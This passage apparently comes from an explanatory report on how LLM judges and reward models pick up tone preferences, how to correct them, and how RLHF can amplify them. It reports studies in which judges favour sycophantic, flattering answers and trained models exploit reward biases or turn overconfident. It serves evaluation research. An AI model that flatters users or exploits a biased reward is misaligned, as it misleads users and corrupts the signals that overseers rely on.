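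These figures also show why an evaluator can't use Arena's estimate of γ to correct an LLM judge. In CALM, the judges of 2024 mostly preferred unemotional answers to cheerful ones. A correction based on Arena's voters would lower the scores of cheerful answers, which those judges had already marked down.

### Adjusting an LLM judge's scores

Researchers have used the same technique with LLM judges, though the examples control for length and formatting, not tone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model for Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an LLM judge. Length had more influence than formatting.

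Single-answer scores need a simpler formula. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) fitted a regression that explains a judge's score by the writing method, the model that wrote the text and the text's length. It then set the effect of length to zero. A version for tone would be

s = m + λt + e

where s is the judge's score, m is the average for the model that wrote the answer, t is 1 for a cheerful answer and 0 for a neutral one, λ is the estimated effect of cheerfulness, and e is everything else. The adjusted score is s − λt. If λ is 0.7, a cheerful answer with a score of 8 gets 7.3, and a neutral answer keeps its score.

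Adjusting an unbiased judge's scores can make the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for bias to find the best items in a set. With a simulated unbiased judge, the ordinary model found 86% of the top items and the one with the extra terms found 79%. The extra terms should have been zero, but the model had to estimate them from limited, noisy data. This is a reason to test a judge for tone bias before adjusting its scores.

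### Confounding tone with quality

When cheerful answers score higher, the regression can't show whether the judge likes cheerfulness or the answers are better. Arena acknowledges this problem, called confounding, and notes that positive sentiment may go together with answer quality. Li and colleagues give a similar example for length. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so an adjustment for length can penalise the explanation.

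Let λ be the true effect of cheerfulness on the judge's score, and δ the average amount by which a model's cheerful answers really are better than its neutral ones. The regression estimates only their sum, λ + δ, and the adjustment subtracts that whole sum from the score of every cheerful answer.

If the judge adds 0.2 points for cheerfulness and cheerful answers are also 0.5 points better, the adjustment removes 0.7 points, which leaves their scores 0.5 points too low. Even if the judge were unbiased (λ = 0), the adjustment would still remove the 0.5 points. It can also miss a bias. If cheerful answers are 0.5 points worse and the judge adds 0.5 for cheerfulness, the estimate is zero and the adjustment changes nothing.

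Including the model in the regression solves only part of the problem. It prevents cheerfulness from looking valuable just because a strong model's answers are usually cheerful. But the same model might write cheerfully when it has solved a problem and apologetically when it hasn't, and the regression would still attribute that difference in quality to tone.

In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link with length effectively disappeared once the regression also included human scores for the same answers. The judges had apparently rewarded the longer answers for their quality, so adjusting for length alone would have removed marks that people thought the answers deserved.

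Human scores can therefore help, but someone has to collect them, and people may have tone preferences of their own, as Arena's voters seem to. *Play Favorites* warns that simply replacing human scores with an LLM judge's would make the method circular. If both judges mark down sad answers, for example, the penalty will look like a real difference in quality.

A better way to estimate λ is to use paired rewrites. If the rewrites preserve the content, both versions of an answer deserve the same score, so δ is zero and any average difference comes from tone. An evaluator could measure λ on a few hundred such pairs and then apply it to ordinary answers. Li and colleagues say they hope to run randomised trials on Arena for the same reason.

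### Averages and individual verdicts

Even a correct λ is only an average, so adjusting by it can leave individual scores wrong. Suppose a judge takes 2 points off half of all sad answers and nothing off the rest. The average penalty is 1 point, so the adjustment adds 1 point to every sad answer. This corrects the mean, but the answers that were penalized are still 1 point too low and the others are now 1 point too high.

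This matters little for a leaderboard, where errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. It matters more for a student whose sad but correct essay gets only one mark, because there are no other marks to offset an error. For pairwise comparison, the adjusted Bradley–Terry model changes only the ratings calculated from the verdicts, so it doesn't correct individual verdicts where the judge picked the wrong answer because of the answer's tone.

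Rewriting changes each answer separately, so it could in principle correct individual verdicts as well as averages. Priest's results cast doubt on whether it does so reliably, because some average gaps almost vanished while individual decisions stayed about as inconsistent as before. For a decision about one person, an evaluator could have the judge grade both the original answer and its neutral rewrite, and ask a human to review the answer when the grades differ.

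## How training creates tone preferences and how retraining reduces them

Retraining changes the judge itself, unlike neutral rewriting and statistical adjustment. It uses examples in which tone is a misleading cue to quality. Retrained judges have made far fewer errors on the kinds of misleading cue they were trained on, but nobody seems to have shown how much retraining helps with emotional tone. The training examples can also make a judge penalize a tone instead of ignoring it.

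### How a tone acquires value

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where someone has marked one answer as better. It gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, as on Arena's leaderboard. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data don't contain the reasons for those choices, so any feature more common among preferred answers can raise an answer's score.

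Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a cheerful answer and a neutral one. The people ranking the answers don't care about tone. If only one answer is correct, they pick it nine times out of ten. If both are correct or both are wrong, they choose at random.

| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Cheerful answer preferred | Neutral answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cheerful one | 500 | 450 | 50 |
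| Only the neutral one | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Both | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

A reward model that can recognise correct answers can fit these choices without using tone. If it can't recognise them, the score bonus that best fits the cheerful answers' 62% win rate is ln(620/380), or about 0.49, and the model will give that bonus to every cheerful answer, including the wrong ones. Most real reward models can check some answers but not others, so they would probably learn a smaller bonus.

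If the people doing the ranking like a tone for its own sake, as Arena's voters seem to, even a model that recognises every correct answer will learn to reward it. The raters' own condition could matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model can absorb shifts in the human rater's state, and proposes a way to audit preference data for them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly.)

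### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for learned preferences of this kind in four reward models and three LLM judges, covering length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Only sycophancy concerns tone, and only partly, because it includes agreeing with the user as well as flattering them. In one example, a plain answer about exercise is changed to open with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

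GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to take the feature out again. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these two rewrites with each other, so side effects of the rewriting should appear in both. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. There were two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
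- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of the people.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. Jargon shows how a weak pattern in the training data can become a strong preference. In a sample of that data, when only one answer contained jargon, people preferred it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where little else differed, people chose the version with more jargon about 21% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Perhaps people had liked something else about the answers with jargon in the training data, as the raters in the invented table liked correctness.

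When tested for sycophancy, the LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, only a little better than the 50% disagreement expected if they ignored the content.

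The three people didn't agree much with one another either. Based on the published agreement rate, they all made the same choice on only 19 of the 85 sycophancy pairs with a clear majority. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed 25% of the time, or on about 21 pairs. There may not have been a shared human preference for the models to match.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

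Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples that break the link between a feature and winning. For sycophancy, it works like this:

1. Find training pairs in which neither answer is sycophantic.
2. Have GPT-4o make the rejected answer sycophantic.
3. Add a new pair in which the original preferred answer beats the sycophantic one.
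4. Fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs.

The retraining used 500 new pairs for sycophancy and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other features. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
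| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But miscalibration on sycophancy, the only feature related to tone, rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The interval for that change includes a real improvement, so the result is inconclusive. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models had already favoured sycophancy less than people did. They didn't retrain the LLM judges, which had a much stronger preference for sycophancy.

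The invented table shows how overcorrection happens. Each counterfactual pair adds a loss for the cheerful answer. After 240 pairs, the cheerful and neutral answers have 620 wins each, and the bonus is zero. After 500, it is ln(620/880), or −0.35, so the model penalises cheerfulness. Adding 500 pairs in each direction instead would only halve the original bonus, to 0.24, and adding more in equal numbers would never turn it into a penalty.

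### JudgeBiasBench's bias-aware training

Zhou and colleagues used a similar method against the biases in their benchmark. GPT-4o rewrote rejected answers to contain a misleading cue, such as emotional wording or a fake source, and then checked that the preferred answer was still better. Two people reviewed 14 of the sentiment examples. They found that 13 had the intended tone and that the preferred answer was still better in all 14.

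For judges that write verdicts, the training had two stages. The judge first learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o. Then came reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO:

1. The judge writes several verdicts on the same pair, each with reasons.
2. Software rewards each one for picking the preferred answer and for following the required format.
3. Training makes the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

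For reward models, Zhou and colleagues used contrastive learning, which compares the preferred answer with several rejected ones at once. If s⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the rejected ones, training minimises

L = −log[ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

where τ, set to 0.5, controls how much the training concentrates on the closest competitor. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the plain rejected answer 0 and its cheerful version 1.5. The push to lower a rejected answer's score is proportional to exp(sⱼ/τ), so it is about 20 times as strong for the cheerful version. Training therefore works hardest on the answers that tone has helped most.

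The next table compares judges that trained on ordinary pairs with judges whose training also included biased ones. JudgeBench is a second general test.

| Judge | Training pairs | Original pairs correct (%) | Biased pairs correct (%) | Bias sensitivity rate (%) | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.3 | 37.1 |
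| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | With biased pairs | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | With biased pairs | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 |
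| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | With biased pairs | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 |

Training with biased pairs cut the sensitivity rate by almost half for the judge that writes verdicts and by roughly two thirds for the reward models. The reward models' training objective also changed, but the data accounted for most of the reduction. With the contrastive objective held fixed, adding biased pairs lowered the Qwen reward model's rate from 30.4% to 12.2%.

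Retraining lowered accuracy modestly, by 1 to 3 points on the original pairs and 3 to 4 on JudgeBench, and barely changed RewardBench scores. Adding more biased data made the trade-off worse. The judge that writes verdicts was trained on one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its sensitivity rate was slightly higher (11.9%) and its RewardBench score fell to 75.2%.

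These rates cover all the biases together, and Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate sentiment rate after training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's sentiment rate was 12.3%, less than half its overall rate, so sentiment bias had less room to fall. Most of the improvement could have come from reducing other biases, such as length bias.

### Why the gains may be overstated

All three retrained judges did 5 to 7 points better on the biased pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. In most of the biased pairs, the cue is in the worse answer, as it was in training, so the judges may have learned to gain accuracy by penalising the cue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filtering may also have made the biased pairs easier. Testing the judges with emotional wording in the better answer would help separate the two explanations.

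The test examples also resemble the training examples. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the test examples, but both used the same list of biases. A judge could learn to spot the exaggerated cheerfulness that a language model produces on request and still be swayed by the milder cheerfulness of ordinary answers. Emotional answers written by people would be a harder test.

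Retraining also covers only the tones that someone thought to include in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried OffsetBias, an earlier training set designed to reduce judge biases, but it lowered the Qwen reward model's sensitivity rate only from 33.3% to 29.6%. They think the drop was small partly because OffsetBias doesn't model the separate biases explicitly and partly because the training procedure differed. A direct test for tone would be to retrain a judge on cheerful and sad answers and then see how it grades angry ones.

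### A reward with visible weights

Another approach is to build a reward whose preferences people can read and edit. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₈₉g₈₉

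where g is the score on an item and w is its weight. To set the weights, they had a model read the constitution and rank several answers to each question, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS-20B and close to zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B, which had favoured sycophantic answers even with the constitution in its prompt. This preference would be hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here it could be read from a single weight.

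Gaebler and colleagues corrected it in two ways. One was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − cσ(g_sycophancy + g_contrarian)

Here c sets the size of the penalty, σ is the standard deviation of the original reward (not the function in the Bradley–Terry model), and g_contrarian measures the opposite fault of disagreeing with users just to seem independent. They used r′ to select the best answer to each question from a fixed set, then fine-tuned the models on those answers. Next, they had the models rate the same text after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments, so this correction did carry over to a new kind of text. Some of the gap remained, partly because the sycophancy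 scores were imprecise.

The other correction was a sign constraint, which requires weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. The data still determine the sizes of the weights. Two items about political arguments were exempt. The constraint gave similar results. For Gemma, it would probably set the sycophancy weight to zero, which removes the reward for sycophancy without adding a penalty. It also can't stop a bias from entering through another item. If sycophantic answers tend to score well on an item about caring for the user, a positive weight on that item could still favour them.

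### Tasks where tone should count

A judge that has learned to ignore tone may grade empathy badly, and one that has learned to penalize emotional wording could mark down a kind reply to someone in mourning. The general benchmarks might not reveal this, since Zhou and colleagues describe them as covering chat, reasoning and safety. An evaluator could check by comparing the judge's empathy ratings with experts' ratings before and after retraining.

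Gaebler and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their rubric first measured sycophancy by features such as praise, but praise can be deserved, and they warn that training against such features may discourage deserved praise. They changed the item so that the grader requests a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion and checks whether the conclusion changes. The grader then does not penalise a warm answer if its conclusion is the same either way.

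A sensible precaution when retraining a judge would be to add pairs in which the instructions ask for warmth and the warm answer is preferred. The judge would then have to use the instructions to decide how much tone should count. Nobody seems to have tested this on emotional tone.

### When a biased judge trains another model

A small tone bonus can have a large effect when another model trains on the scores. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer y becomes

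π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × exp(r(y)/k)

where a smaller k means that the reward counts for more. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are cheerful, and the only difference in reward is the 0.49 bonus from the invented example. With k = 1, the share of cheerful answers rises to 41%. With k = 0.1, it rises to 98%, although the people who ranked the original answers didn't care about cheerfulness at all.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for answers that agree with the user. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the initial change is proportional to

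p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of other answers)

Training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average, whatever the reason. The proposed fix changes training so that agreement can't increase, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

The clearest measured case of bias passing from labels to a trained model concerns gender. Gaebler and colleagues took labels showing which of two job recommendations was preferred and switched a growing share of them to favour gender stereotypes. They trained neural reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to select training answers for GPT-OSS-20B. The more labels they switched, the more often the model recommended stereotypical jobs. It also recommended more stereotypical films, though films weren't part of the training.

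The recommendations changed little with the rubric-based reward. The rubric could record that a person's gender had affected a recommendation, but not which gender it had favoured, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype. A rubric item for cheerfulness wouldn't offer the same protection, because a positive weight on it would directly reward cheerfulness.

Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a model with GRPO. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. If tone includes confidence, the length penalty created a tone problem.

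Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to a new bias can all give identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The trained model may write answers unlike any in the set, so developers also need to check the tone and accuracy of what it writes after training.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a judge's preference for cheerful or sad wording passes to a model trained on its verdicts. The job-recommendation experiment could be adapted to measure this by switching a growing share of preferences to the cheerful answer, then checking how cheerful and how accurate the trained model becomes. It would also be worth repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning, because the original selected from fixed sets of answers, while reinforcement learning lets the model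 write new ones and gives it more opportunity to exploit the bias.
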